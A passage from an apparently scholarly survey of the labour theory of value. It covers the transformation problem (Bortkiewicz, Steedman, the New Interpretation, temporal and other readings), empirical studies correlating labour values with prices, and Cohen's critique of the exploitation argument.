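Dividing one equation by the other gets rid of *r*. If *x* is the price of iron in corn, what remains is 2*x*² − *x* − 3 = 0, and the only positive solution is 1.5. The rate of profit is then 50 per cent. The equations settle nothing except this ratio and this rate, so we can still choose the unit of money. Choosing it to keep the total price at 24 gives the last column:

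| | At labour values | Marx's correction | Inputs priced consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the iron output | 6 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Price of the corn output | 18 | 16.8 | 16 |
| Total price | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total profit | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Rate of profit | 33% and 71% | 60% | 50% |

So when total price equals total value, Marx's other equality fails, because profit is 8 and surplus value is 9. If prices are higher, with iron at 1.5 and corn at 1, profit is also 9, but total price is then 27 and total value is still 24. Marx's formula for the rate of profit divides surplus value by capital, both measured in labour values. It gives 60 per cent, but the true rate is 50 per cent whatever unit prices are measured in.

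The owners' surplus is 9 units of corn, which contain 9 hours of labour. Corn sells for less than its labour value, at 8/9 of a unit of money, so the surplus is worth 8 units of money even though no labour is missing. Both equalities can hold in special cases, such as an economy where every industry combines materials and labour in the same proportions. In that economy, goods already sell at their labour values, so no correction is needed.

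Bortkiewicz's own example had three industries, making means of production, workers' goods and luxuries. With prices measured in gold, which he counted as a luxury, total profit and total surplus value were both 200, but total price was 1,000 and total value 875. Marx's formula gave a profit rate of 29.6 per cent, while the correct rate was 25. Bortkiewicz then changed the figures so that the luxury industry used far more materials and machinery for each worker. The rate given by Marx's formula fell to 21.6 per cent, but the correct rate stayed at 25. Ricardo had already taught that changes in how luxuries are made cannot affect the rate of profit, because nobody needs luxuries to produce anything else.

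He also found a case in which Marx's answer is impossible. In it, workers' goods are made with labour and no materials, and the employers pay for the labour in those same goods. They hand over 180 units and end the year with 300. Their gain is two-thirds of their outlay whatever the goods sell for, because the outlay and the product are the same goods. Marx's method gives every industry a rate of about 32 per cent, which these employers could not have at any price.

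Bortkiewicz thought his correction repaired Marx's theory, and Sweezy agreed. The correction shows that four statements cannot all be true of the iron and corn economy: that inputs and outputs have the same prices, that profit rates are equal, that total price equals total labour value, and that total profit equals total surplus value. It does not refute the weaker claim that the owners make a profit because the workers get less than the whole net product. If the wage were a whole unit of corn an hour, the workers would receive all 18 units and profit would be zero.

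### Redundancy

Bortkiewicz's equations, as written above, contain quantities of iron, hours of work and a wage in corn, but no labour values. In 1971 the American economist Paul Samuelson made this the main charge against the theory. He described the transformation of values into prices as writing down one set of numbers, erasing them, and writing in another.

In *Value Price and Profit*, the British economist Ian Steedman pointed out that Marx's value quantities themselves depend on the physical conditions of production and on how workers and owners divide the net product. Prices can be calculated directly from the same data, so there is no need to calculate labour values first. In his example of an economy that produces iron, gold and corn, Marx's formula also gives the wrong profit rate. It gives about 45 per cent, while consistent prices give about 52, so the formula can understate the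 rate as well as overstate it.

Labour values can be redundant without the theory being false. Nobody needs the average height of a football team if they have the height of each player, but the team still has an average height. Labour values can even be used to calculate prices. Bortkiewicz started with a table of labour values for each industry and reached the correct prices. But Tugan-Baranowsky had shown that one can equally well start with prices and the profit rate and work back to labour values. If the calculation works in both directions, it gives no reason to think that labour values are more basic than prices.

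A Marxist might answer, following Sen, that calculating a price is not causing it. That is true, but the Marxist still needs some evidence that labour values influence prices. In *The Labour Theory of Value, Simple Commodity Production and the Transformation Problem*, Jefferies (2021) reopens several charges that economists now widely accept, including the charge that surplus value is superfluous.

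### Steedman's negative surplus value

Many Marxists gave up Marx's two equalities and fell back on the weaker claim. The Japanese economist Michio Morishima called a general version of it the fundamental Marxian theorem: owners make a profit if and only if surplus value is positive. (John Roemer later showed that a similar theorem holds for inputs other than labour, which matters most for the moral claim.)

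In 1975 Steedman produced an apparent counterexample, in which each industry makes two goods at once, as sheep farmers produce both wool and mutton. Lucas and Serrano (2017), in *Understanding and overcoming the “positive profits with negative surplus-value” paradox*, work through it in detail:

| | Used up | Hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First process | 25 A | 5 | 30 A and 5 B |
| Second process | 10 B | 1 | 3 A and 12 B |

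The wages for these six hours buy 3 A and 5 B. The net product is 8 A and 7 B, so the owners are left with 5 A and 2 B.

After replacing the materials it uses up, the first process yields 5 A and 5 B from five hours of labour, so one A and one B together must have a labour value of 1 hour. The second yields 3 A and 2 B from one hour. The only labour values that fit both processes are −1 for A and 2 for B. The workers receive 3 A and 5 B, which therefore contain (3 × −1) + (5 × 2) = 7 hours of labour. They worked six hours, so surplus value is −1. Yet the owners make a profit. If the wage is 1 an hour, paid at the end of the year, and A costs a third and B costs 1, both processes earn 20 per cent on the materials.

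A negative labour value means that the economy could make more of a good with less total labour. To get one more A and no more B, it would run the second process for one more hour and the first for two fewer, saving an hour of work overall. The second process makes more of both goods per hour than the first, but owners still use the first because it ties up only a sixth as much money for each hour of labour.

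Steedman concluded, in a passage that Stamatis quotes in *Die marxsche Werttheorie und das Problem der negativen Arbeitswerte*, that positive surplus value is neither necessary nor sufficient for positive profit. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2020), in *The Meretricious Charms of Physical Quantities*, grants that such results are elegant but asks what they signify. They matter at least for the theorem, because one exception, however contrived, refutes an "if and only if" claim. How often such exceptions occur in real economies is a separate question.

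Lucas and Serrano argue that the paradox comes from asking how much labour it would take to make exactly the workers' goods and nothing else. This economy can't do that, because it would have to run the first process for nine hours and the second for minus two. They suggest asking instead how far the whole economy could shrink and still cover the wages. At five-sevenths of its present size, it would make just enough B and more than enough A in about 4.3 hours. The workers work six hours, so they do about 1.7 hours of surplus labour.

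Morishima had proposed a different measure, the fewest hours needed to make at least the workers' goods. Running only the second process would take 2.5 hours, leaving 3.5 hours of surplus labour. Lucas and Serrano object that this relies on a mix of methods that no profit-seeking owner has chosen, and that the hours for separate bundles of goods don't add up to the hours for all of them. The second objection also applies to their own measure, by which the workers' goods need 4.3 hours and the owners' goods 3.75, together more than the six hours it took to make both.

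So people in Steedman's economy still work longer than they would need to if they were providing only for themselves. But Marx also gave each good its own labour value and calculated surplus value by adding and subtracting these values. With joint products, that method can produce a negative number even while the owners profit. One possible fix is to divide the inputs between the products, assigning some of the grass to the wool and the rest to the mutton. Dunn (2004), in *Negative values in pure joint production*, reports that even two sympathetic economists, Gérard Duménil and Dominique Lévy, thought the theory of value provided no way to do this.

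### The New Interpretation

Other defenders have argued that Bortkiewicz and Steedman misdescribed Marx's quantities. Duncan Foley in 1982 and Duménil in 1983 independently proposed an approach later called the New Interpretation, which changes two definitions. The total that has to match hours of labour is the price of the net product, and the value of labour power is the number of hours that the money wage represents, whatever workers buy with it.

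A good reason for using the net product is that the total of 24 in the iron and corn economy counts some labour twice, once in the iron and again in the corn made with it. The year's work was only 18 hours, and its net product was 18 units of corn. If those 18 units sell for 18, corn costs 1 and iron costs 1.5. Wages are then 9 and profit is 9, so profit equals the unpaid labour. The capital is 18, half of it iron and half wages, and the profit rate is 50 per cent, as Bortkiewicz's equations require. The reading also works for Steedman's economy, where wages are 62 per cent of the price of the net product, so about 3.7 of the six hours are paid and 2.3 are unpaid.

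But these results could not have come out otherwise. The price of the net product consists of wages and profit, so once we let that price stand for the hours worked, profit has to equal the hours that wages don't cover. Suppose the iron owners form a cartel and double their price to 3, while corn stays at 1. The rate of profit is then 71 per cent in iron and 9 per cent in corn. The rates are no longer equal, but total profit is still 9 and still equals the unpaid labour. Lucas and Serrano make the same complaint about Steedman's example. They say his paradox cannot arise in the New Interpretation because its definitions don't use the physical quantities that produced the paradox.

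Its supporters can reply that an accounting rule is not meant to be a discovery. It lets them say how many hours of an average eight-hour day go to wages and how many to profit, which is intelligible and can be calculated from national accounts. But the rule doesn't show whether labour governs prices. It also changes the meaning of exploitation, which no longer depends on the labour in the goods that workers buy. Steedman's workers, who are not exploited at all under Marx's own definition, are exploited under the new one.

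### The temporal single-system interpretation

Andrew Kliman and Alan Freeman, among others, deny that Marx made a mistake. They object to Bortkiewicz's assumption that inputs and outputs must have the same prices. A baker buys flour in January and sells bread in February, and flour may not cost the same in both months. Prices have to match only between the end of one period and the start of the next. Their reading is temporal for this reason. It is single-system because a product's value includes the new labour and the price its maker paid for materials, not the labour that went into those materials.

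On this reading Marx's 7.2 and 16.8 are correct. Iron cost 1 when the owners bought it and 1.2 when they sold it. In the second year they buy it at 1.2, and the procedure starts again. If one unit of money goes on representing one hour, the accounts develop like this:

| | Capital laid out | Surplus value and profit | Total value and total price | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15 | 9 | 24 | 60% |
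| Year 2 | 15.6 | 9.6 | 25.2 | 61.5% |
| Year 3 | 16.6 | 9.4 | 26.1 | 56.7% |
| Year 4 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 26.6 | 53.4% |
| In the long run | 18 | 9 | 27 | 50% |

Both of Marx's equalities hold every year, and so does his formula for the rate of profit. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because what Marx wrote implies no contradiction if prices can change between purchase and sale. A critic who says it must imply one has added the premise that prices stay the same.

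It is less clear that the premise was unreasonable. Bortkiewicz was describing an economy that repeats every year with the same methods and wage. Left alone, the prices in the table settle at his ratio of 1.5, with his profit rate of 50 per cent. Both sides therefore give the same long-run prices of production.

The second year shows a drawback of this reading. Surplus value rises from 9 to 9.6, although everyone works the same hours for the same amount of corn, because corn was cheaper when the owners paid the wages. Marx usually wrote as though surplus value arose in production and competition then shared it out, but here last year's prices help to determine how much of it there is. This isn't circular, since each year's values depend on earlier prices and not on that year's prices. But labour values can no longer explain prices independently. The two equalities also hold again however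 the owners divide the profit. If all 9 of the profit in year 1 had gone to iron, for example, the totals would still have matched.

Freeman has also accused the critics of inconsistency. In *Negative net products with positive profits*, he argues that owners can make a profit even while society uses up more of some good than it produces, so the critics' own fundamental Marxian theorem is false. He thinks this is normal when there is technical progress. The theorem assumes that an economy can replace everything it uses, so it is certainly a poor guide to one that is running down its stock of something. That is a reason to be careful with the theorem, but it gives no independent support to the temporal reading of Marx.

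### Moseley's reading and Lyu's

Fred Moseley, an American economist, agrees that Marx made no mistake, but his defence doesn't rely on the passage of time. In *Money and Totality* (2016) he argues that Marx took capital as a given sum of money, already at the prices employers really pay, and so had no labour values to convert. The theory then explains how much that sum grows. In the iron and corn economy, the owners advance 9 for iron and 9 for wages. The 18 hours of work add 18, so surplus value is 9, a profit rate of 50 per cent on the capital of 18. The iron industry, with costs of 6, sells its output for 9, and the corn industry, with costs of 12, sells its output for 18. Inputs and outputs have the same prices, and both equalities hold.

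The 9 for iron comes from pricing 6 units at 1.5, which is the price the theory was supposed to explain. If we had started with iron at 1, we would have ended with a different price. To find a starting price that matches the final one, we need Bortkiewicz's equations or a price list. Moseley answers that Marx wanted to explain the increase in the original sum and had no need to explain the sum itself. This may be a fair account of Marx's purpose, but it gives up much of the theory's claim about prices.

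Marx counted skilled work as a multiple of simple work, a detail that nearly everyone in this debate ignored until recently. Lyu (2026), in *Feasible Sets and the Transformation of Values*, points out that economists have usually treated the multiples as fixed, often at 1. Lyu proposes letting them vary, provided that workers in every industry create at least as much value as their wage goods contain, and proves that if an economy produces a surplus, some permitted set of multiples makes both of Marx's equalities true for a reasonable range of profit rates. The proof doesn't require redefining labour power or bringing in time.

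The idea works for iron and corn if we count each hour of iron work as one and two-thirds hours of corn work. Total value is then 30 and surplus value is 10, and prices with a profit rate of 50 per cent can have exactly the same totals. But this multiple makes the labour value of iron 1.5 times that of corn, which is the ratio of their prices. We had no reason in the work itself to pick one and two-thirds. The iron workers get the same wage as the corn workers and may be no more skilled. We chose the multiple to make the figures fit, and the limits hardly restrict the choice, since they allow anything from about 0.45 to 7 in this economy. This is much like saving Ricardo's exact theory by giving each trade whatever profit rate makes the theory fit.

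Lyu recognises that someone has to find out which multiples a society really uses. A second preprint, *A Geometric Approach to the Transformation Problem of Values* (Lyu, 2026), derives them from the pattern of wages and the lower limit, and tries the method on Chinese data for 2017 covering 1,272 sectors. Lyu reports that it matches the overall share of profit much better than treating all labour alike. This is at least a test the method could have failed. But Lyu also criticises economists who use wages directly as the multiples for explaining the price system by one of its own results. A method that starts from wages seems open to some of the same criticism.

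### Whether a consistent theory is a true one

A theory can be consistent and still be false, or contain a contradiction and still reach some true conclusions. In *Reclaiming Marx's "Capital"* (2007), Kliman accepts that removing the apparent inconsistencies does not make Marx's conclusions correct, and that only empirical investigation can show whether they are. He complains that economists used a supposed proof of inconsistency as an excuse for not investigating. If his reading of Marx is possible, the complaint is fair on that point.

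Part of the dispute is about what Marx meant. *The transformation of values into prices of production* (2013), for example, argues that the passages people cite for Bortkiewicz's reading mean something completely different. Scholars may settle that one day, but even a letter from Marx endorsing Kliman's reading or Bortkiewicz's would not change actual prices.

Redefining a theory's terms to make it consistent can also mean that it rules out less. On Bortkiewicz's reading, the claim that total profit equals total surplus value ruled out some outcomes, including the one in the iron and corn economy, so it was false there. On the New Interpretation and the temporal reading, the claim is true of that economy and would stay true if a cartel doubled the price of iron. A defender who adopts one of these readings can no longer offer the equality as evidence that profit comes from surplus labour,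 since the equality would hold even if profit came from somewhere else.

He would have to look for a consequence that could turn out false, and the temporal reading may have one. Marx predicted that the rate of profit would tend to fall as owners replaced workers with machines. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio argued that if real wages stay the same, a machine that cuts its owner's costs cannot lower the general rate of profit. Kliman and Freeman measure the rate against what owners originally paid for their machines, and by that measure it can fall when newer machines are cheaper. Foley, who rejects their reading, accepted that their examples show this is possible. Whether it has actually happened depends on what firms paid for their machines and what they earned from them, which he could look up in their accounts.

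## Whether price data can show the theory false

Governments now publish tables of what each industry buys from every other industry, so economists can estimate the labour in a whole sector's products and compare it with what the sector earns. The American economist Anwar Shaikh pioneered the method in the 1980s, and others have since applied it to dozens of countries. Most of these studies report a very close match. Critics answer that the match would be nearly as close if the labour theory were false. (The dispute doesn't affect readings of the theory that predict nothing about prices.)

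### How economists estimate labour values

Economists call these tables input-output tables. An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works:

| | Sales | Farm produce bought | Machinery bought | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | £100m | £20m | £10m | 2.7m |
| Machinery | £50m | £0 | £10m | 2m |

1. Divide hours by sales to find the direct labour in a pound's worth of output. This is 0.04 hours for machinery and 0.027 for farming.
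2. Add the labour in the inputs. A pound's worth of machinery uses up 20p of other machinery, so its total labour *m* must satisfy *m* = 0.04 + 0.2*m*, which gives 0.05 hours. For farming, *f* = 0.027 + 0.2*f* + (0.1 × 0.05), which gives 0.04 hours.
3. Multiply by sales. The year's machinery contains 2.5 million hours of labour and the farm produce 4 million.
4. Compare the hours with the sales. An hour of labour sells for £20 as machinery and for £25 as farm produce.

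If goods sold exactly at their labour values, the last two figures would be equal. For a real economy, a computer solves about a hundred such equations together.

*The Empirics of the Labour Theory of Value* (Cockshott, Cottrell and Valle Baeza, 2014) proves that the estimate of labour need not depend on prices, even though the table records purchases in pounds. If the price of machinery doubled, a pound's worth would contain half as much labour, but farmers would spend twice as many pounds on it, so the labour counted towards farming would stay the same. Many tables list wage bills instead of hours, and for those the proof assumes that every industry pays the same hourly wage. The proof also requires a separate line for each product, but real tables combine products in lines such as "aircraft and parts", so some error remains.

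### What the studies report

In *The Empirical Strength of the Labour Theory of Value*, Shaikh (1998) found in Ricardo and Marx the claims that competition keeps market prices near prices of production and that labour largely determines prices of production. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Possible empirical evidence for the LTV*, Shaikh took Ricardo's limit of about 7 per cent on other influences to mean that labour should account for at least 93 per cent of relative prices, and he compared the two for 71 American sectors in 1972. He later did the same for 1998. Sabatino (2026), who studied with Shaikh and has repeated the later calculation, reports in *Humbug Labor Values* that Shaikh concluded that labour values explain virtually all the variation in what sectors earn.

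For Britain, Cockshott and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between sectors' labour values and their sales. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of figures lie on a straight rising line, and 0 means they show no linear trend.) They used wage bills to stand for labour. When they converted the wage bills into hours, using average pay in each industry, the correlation fell only to 0.96. David Zachariah found a similarly strong correlation in 2006 using the Swedish tables, which list labour in years of work.

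Işıkara and Mokre's *Price-Value Deviations and the Labor Theory of Value* (2021) covered 42 countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that prices differed from labour values by small and stable amounts. Their later book on the subject uses data from 159 industries in 44 countries from 1995 to 2020. A review of the book in Counterfire, a British socialist magazine, gives the typical difference as 10 to 20 per cent in almost every country, and reports that prices of production are only one or two percentage points closer to market prices than labour values are. Green Left's *Imperialism and environmental degradation under the light of Marx’s value theory* reports that market prices moved around prices of production in 85 industries and converged towards them in another 35, but showed no strong connection with them in 11.

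Unless bad data explain it, a difference of 10 to 20 per cent contradicts the claim that goods sell exactly at their labour values, but few defenders claim this. They say that prices are close to labour values, and the critics' main complaint is that the studies make a close match too easy to achieve.

### Industry size

Suppose that an economy makes four goods, and that the labour in a good has nothing to do with its price:

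| | Units sold | Hours per unit | Price per unit | Total hours | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 1,000 | 1 | £40 | 1,000 | £40,000 |
| Lamps | 10,000 | 2 | £20 | 20,000 | £200,000 |
| Rugs | 100,000 | 1 | £20 | 100,000 | £2m |
| Chairs | 1,000,000 | 2 | £40 | 2m | £40m |

One of the one-hour goods costs £20 and the other £40, and the same is true of the two-hour goods. The correlation between hours per unit and price per unit is therefore zero. But the correlation between total hours and total sales is 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, which many of these studies use, and even higher on an ordinary one. The chair industry uses more labour and sells more than the kettle industry because it makes a thousand times as many goods.

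Andrew Kliman, whose defence of Marx's consistency relies on the passage of time, thinks that this explains the studies' results. In *New Evidence on Sectoral Prices and Values* (1999), he used American figures for each year from 1977 to 1997. He first found an average correlation slightly higher than any in the earlier studies. Then he removed the effect of size by dividing each sector's sales, and its labour value, by its costs. This gave each sector two markups over cost, one for its sales and one for its labour value. If goods sell at their labour values, a sector with a high markup in labour value should also have a high markup in price.

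Kliman found that differences in labour value accounted for 0.3 per cent of the differences in price on average, and for no more than 1 per cent in any year. The theory implies that a 10 per cent difference in labour value goes with a 10 per cent difference in price, but his average estimate was half a per cent, and in a third of the years the estimate was negative. He also checked whether each sector's price was closer to its own labour value than to those of other sectors, but over the whole period the average distance was 0.125 in both cases. The published version, *The law of value and laws of statistics* (Kliman 2002), concludes that prices and values look close only because the figures for all sectors are bunched together.

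Defenders object to the division by costs. In a reply on the mailing list where Kliman announced his results, one of them argued that costs also depend on labour, since they consist of wages and of materials that other workers made. If a wardrobe takes ten times as much labour as a stool and sells for ten times as much, its costs are probably about ten times as high too. Dividing by costs then gives both about the same markup, so the data no longer show the theory's success in predicting their prices. Cockshott and Cottrell (2005), in *Robust correlations between prices and labour values*, describe this as dividing through by the signal to leave the noise.

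Kliman (2005), in *Reply to Cockshott and Cottrell*, answered that the division destroys the correlation only because the theory is false. He is right about the exact theory, because if every price equalled its labour value, prices and values would still be equal after he divided both by the same costs. But a theory that is only roughly true could fail his test, because the differences that remain may be mostly error. Comparing totals, by contrast, is too easy a test, since even the four invented industries pass it.

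Kliman's result is also consistent with some of what Marx wrote about prices. If competition equalises profit rates, sectors that use a lot of labour won't have higher markups, which is roughly what he found. Kliman (2004) says in *Spurious Value-Price Correlations* that Marx rejected the theory these studies test.

### The choice of units

The political economists Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler also raised the objection about size in *Capital as Power* (2009) and in later exchanges. They said that Marx's theory was about individual goods, so a proper test would compare price per unit with labour per unit. Cockshott and colleagues reply that this comparison makes no sense, because calculating a correlation requires averaging the prices, and nobody can average dollars per barrel of oil with dollars per pencil. They add that many industries have no obvious unit. In the weapons industry,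 for example, it could be a bullet, a tank or an atom bomb.

They have a point, as the invented table shows. If the chair makers count in dozens, a unit of chairs takes 24 hours and costs £480. The correlation between hours and price per unit then rises from zero to 0.997, although nothing in the economy has changed. Fix (2021), in *How the Labor Theory of Value Emerges from Egalitarianism*, objects that comparing the prices of different things is the whole purpose of prices. That is true, but shoppers can compare prices without calculating a correlation.

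Comparing the price per hour of labour across industries avoids both problems. Kettles sell for £40 per hour of labour, lamps for £10, and rugs and chairs for £20. These figures stay the same whether people count chairs singly or in dozens, and however many they buy. If the theory were exactly true, the figures would be equal, so their spread shows how far wrong it is. A common measure of spread, the standard deviation divided by the average, is about 0.5 for the four goods.

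Cockshott and colleagues accept this test, and Cockshott and Cottrell had already applied it to 100 British sectors in 1997. They also tried other inputs in place of labour, counting for example all the oil that goes directly or indirectly into each sector's products:

| | Correlation with sales | Spread of the ratio to price |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Electricity | 0.83 | 3.7 |
| Oil | 0.80 | 11.4 |
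| Iron and steel | 0.58 | 7.8 |

The spread for labour is much smaller than in the invented economy, so the British figures are not simply an effect of size. Labour is also a far better guide to price than its rivals. However, a high correlation does not show that something is a good guide to price. Oil content has a correlation of 0.80, but its spread is more than fifty times that of labour. For France, *Commodities’ Commodity Content and Prices* (2014) found that the content of some other commodities came closer to prices than labour values did in 1995 and 2005.

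### Wages are prices too

Nitzan and Bichler also object that researchers often estimate labour from wages. A wage is the price of labour power, so these researchers are comparing prices with prices.

The £2 that a customer pays for a loaf shows how this could produce a good fit. The baker pays some of it in wages, keeps some as profit, and gives the rest to the miller, who pays wages, keeps a profit and pays the farmer. If we ignore taxes and imports, the whole £2 eventually becomes somebody's wages or profit. If 60 per cent of the money spent on every product ends up as wages, total labour cost is 60 per cent of sales in every industry, and it will correlate perfectly with sales whatever caused the prices.

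Sabatino tested Shaikh's method by giving it nonsense. She shuffled the American figures among sectors, so that workers in amusements and gambling earned an average of $1.4 million a year and federal employees about $3,000. The fit was still tight. It was also tight with random numbers, and with a table in which she had spelled out the word "HUMBUG" in cells full of ones. The joke is at Shaikh's expense, because in 1974 he had used data that spelled "HUMBUG" to discredit the Cobb-Douglas function, a formula that mainstream economists use to relate output to labour and capital. (Her HUMBUG table is less telling than the others, since the letters multiplied some sectors' sales by a million, and size alone would then produce a good fit.)

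In *‘Testing’ the Labor Theory of Value with Metaphysical Alchemy*, Fix (2026) ran Shaikh's method more than 1,500 times on data from 57 countries between 1995 and 2022. The method's error was larger where workers' share of income varied more between sectors. When he replaced that share with invented figures that were almost the same in every sector, the error nearly disappeared. He also tested a mock "capitalist theory of value", in which sleeping billionaires create all value, by replacing wages with profits in Shaikh's method. This theory also closely fitted the American figures for 2024.

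This is a strong case against treating the fit of wage-based estimates as evidence that labour determines prices. The fit is still somewhat informative, because wages could have taken very different shares in different sectors, and they don't. The case also doesn't refute the British and Swedish results that used hours. Cockshott and colleagues suggest that the right measure may lie between hours and wages, because higher pay partly reflects the labour that went into training people.

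### Fix's alternative

Hours worked correlate with sales even when wage data aren't used, so critics still have to explain the correlation. In his 2021 essay, Fix looks at value added, which is a sector's sales minus what it pays to other firms. By definition, it equals the hours worked times the average hourly wage, plus the owners' income. Some sectors employ hundreds of times as many people as others. If average pay and the owners' share don't differ nearly as much, the sectors with more workers will have more value added, and no theory of value is needed to explain that.

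The American data fit this description. In 2020, differences in employment accounted for about 70 per cent of the differences in value added. Fix measures inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and 1 when one recipient gets everything. The index for average pay between sectors has been about 0.25 over two decades, and owners have received between 5 and 20 per cent of national income.

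He then simulated economies with the real number of workers in every sector but random wages and profits, and discarded those more unequal than the United States. In the rest, labour and value added were on average even more strongly correlated than in the real economy. When he searched for economies with no correlation, those with normal profits had a Gini index of about 0.98 for pay between sectors. In those with normal wages, owners in some sectors took nearly everything and owners in others took almost nothing.

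Fix thinks incomes are similar because people want to earn about what their peers earn. As evidence he cites the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Average offers are around 40 per cent, and players often refuse very low ones. He says these results contradict the labour theory, since nobody worked for the money. But Ricardo and Marx were explaining the prices of goods that people produce for sale, so a gift from an experimenter falls outside their theory.

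Fix's statistical argument doesn't need that psychology. Incomes could be similar because workers leave badly paid trades and investors leave unprofitable ones, as Sabatino suggests. This is Smith's reason why a beaver should exchange for two deer, so a defender of the labour theory may say that Fix has explained why the theory is roughly true. Perhaps he has, as a rule of thumb about large sectors. But on his account labour is not the source of value, because sales follow hours only while pay doesn't vary much and would stop following them if pay varied widely.

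### What would count against the price claim

Defenders accept that some results would weaken their case. *Kliman's 'uncontested proof'*, a 2010 defence of the studies, says that a weak correlation between sectors' labour and sales would make the labour theory a relatively weak theory of exchange. But if Fix's simulations are right, a weak correlation would require an economy of paupers and billionaires unlike any ever observed. The theory was therefore unlikely to fail this test, and passing it adds little support.

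A wide spread in the price of an hour's labour would be better evidence against the theory, as its defenders also accept, but nobody has said in advance how wide is too wide. In a mailing-list exchange in 1997, Kliman argued that an average deviation of 27 per cent meant that prices and values differed quite significantly. Another economist denied this, and said it was very hard to decide how closely data should match a theoretical law. Cockshott and colleagues propose repeating the test on an American table with more than 400 sectors, where averaging would hide fewer exceptions. They expect a somewhat wider spread but don't say what width would change their minds.

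The exact price claim has a riskier consequence. Fröhlich (2010) explains that if profits are proportional to labour, profit rates must be lower in industries with more capital per worker, as they were in the iron and corn economy when goods sold at their labour values. If competition equalises profit rates, this pattern should not appear. Cockshott and Cottrell (2003), in *A note on the organic composition of capital and profit rates*, found it in American data for 1987. This is among the better evidence for the theory, because differences in industry size can't easily produce the pattern. But errors in the data could, because if statisticians overestimate an industry's capital, its profit rate will look too low and its capital per worker too high.

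Even a perfect correlation would not show that labour determines price. Marshall would also expect prices to change when the labour needed changes, so the test between the two theories is whether prices change much when something else does. Suppose that a distiller spends £10 on making a bottle of whisky and keeps it for ten years. If investors expect a return of 5 per cent a year, he needs to sell it for about £16.30. If they come to expect 10 per cent, he needs about £25.90, although the whisky took no more labour to make.

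Someone who says that labour is only the main influence on prices can accept this example, but even that claim can be tested if it includes a limit such as Ricardo's. *A Panel Data Approach to Price-Value Correlations* tested the 93 per cent version in ten developed countries, using data that follow industries over time, and found no support for it.

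## Whether the moral claim about exploitation can be refuted

Even if labour does not govern prices, profit might still wrong the worker. People who think it does often argue like this:

1. Labour alone creates value.
2. The worker receives less value than he creates.
3. The owner receives the rest and gives nothing in return for it.
4. Taking value that someone has created, and giving nothing in return, wrongs that person. **(value judgement)**
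5. So profit wrongs the worker.

The first three lines describe what happens in a mill, though most owners would dispute the third. Only the fourth is a moral claim. When Cohen set out a version of this argument, he left that claim out and then pointed out that it was missing. He thought the missing premise was roughly that, under certain conditions, it is unjust to get something from someone without giving anything in return. He didn't specify the conditions, but there must be some, since a child who accepts a birthday present without giving anything in return does nothing unjust.

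Marx derived the second line from his account of labour power, according to which the wage covers only the worker's living expenses. Cohen showed that the argument does not need that account. If labour creates all the value and the owner gets some of it, the worker must get less than he created, whatever determined his wage. The accounts of any profitable mill show that the owner gets some.

### Labour spent and labour required

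Most people take the first line to be a summary of the labour theory of value. Cohen argued that the labour theory actually implies that it is false:

- According to the theory, a good's value depends on how much labour people would now need to make another one like it.
- So the labour that somebody actually spent on it makes no difference to its value now.
- If that labour had created the value, it would make a difference.
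- So if the theory is true, labour does not create value.

When power-looms reduced the labour needed to weave cloth, cloth already in warehouses lost labour value too, although neither the cloth nor the work that went into it had changed. Cohen's own examples were more extreme. In one, someone bottles clean air without effort while it is free, and people later have to manufacture clean air. The air in the old bottle then has labour value, although nobody worked to produce it.

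Many Marxists would answer that labour creates value only so far as it is socially necessary. Cohen replied that value depends on the labour necessary when the cloth is on the market, not when somebody wove it. The Marxist could say instead that labour creates value if the amount spent turns out to be necessary later, but that only describes cases in which the amount spent happens to equal the amount necessary later. Similarly, if the air pressure is the same today as yesterday, we can work out the height of the mercury in a barometer from yesterday's pressure, but today's pressure holds the mercury up. The difficulty is plainer when a fast weaver finishes in eight hours a bolt that normally takes ten, because the bolt's labour value is ten hours, two more than he worked.

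The same point is a problem for measures of exploitation. In *More on Exploitation and the Labour Theory of Value* (1983), Cohen imagined a worker who spends eight hours making something. Productivity in his industry then falls, so the same product takes twelve hours to make. The goods he buys take nine hours to make, so he gets back more labour than he put in. But if we value his product at the twelve hours it now takes, he has yielded three hours of surplus value and is exploited at a rate of a third. Cohen added that two workmates on the same pay could be exploited at different rates if one spends his money on restaurant meals, which take a lot of labour for their price, and the other on petrol, which takes little.

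Someone could escape Cohen's argument by saying that value really does depend on the labour spent. But then the slow carpenter's table would be worth more than the quick one's, which Marxists have always denied. So a person can believe that labour creates value, in the sense that the amount of labour spent fixes the amount of value, or can believe the labour theory, but not both. (Cohen allowed that a worker who turns cotton into yarn "creates value" in the ordinary way that a sculptor creates beauty. That sense implies nothing about how much value there is.)

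Cohen thought people miss the conflict because each belief seems to support the other. When someone points out that monopoly or waiting affects prices, a Marxist can answer that these only decide who gets the value, and that labour still creates it. If value no longer means whatever lies behind prices, it is hard to say what labour is supposed to be creating, even though the answer sounds like a substantial claim about the economy.

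Cohen argued that even if labour did create value, this would give the worker no claim to it. When lace comes into fashion and its price doubles, the people who now want it have created the extra value, if anybody has, but no one thinks the lace-maker robs them by keeping the money. A defender might reply that wanting lace takes no effort, whereas making it is hard work. That is a good answer, but it bases the worker's claim on effort instead of on having created value, so the defender should rewrite the fourth line of the argument.

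### Making the thing that has value

Cohen thought the charge of exploitation had always rested on a simpler argument, which he called the Plain Argument. The worker makes the product, which has value, and the owner gets some of that value. So the owner gets some of the value of what the worker made. This argument doesn't depend on why the yarn sells for thirty shillings, because the spinner would still have made the yarn even if fashion alone set its price.

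The Plain Argument also makes the spinner's position look more like a serf's. The mill owner takes part of the money from selling the yarn, much as the lord took part of the crop, but the taking is harder to see only because nobody divides up the yarn itself. Jacobin's *Karl Marx Was Right* (2022) repeated Cohen's case for socialist readers and noted that most economists, including many committed Marxists, now reject the labour theory.

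An owner will say that he helped to make the yarn by supplying the mill. Cohen distinguished between making a thing and helping it get made. A man who lends his neighbour a knife helps to get the bread cut without cutting any himself. The distinction is right, but it doesn't show that the lender deserves nothing for the loan. Cohen recognised this, and said that owners might challenge the charge of exploitation by pointing to what they contribute, though they couldn't deny that the workers alone had made the product.

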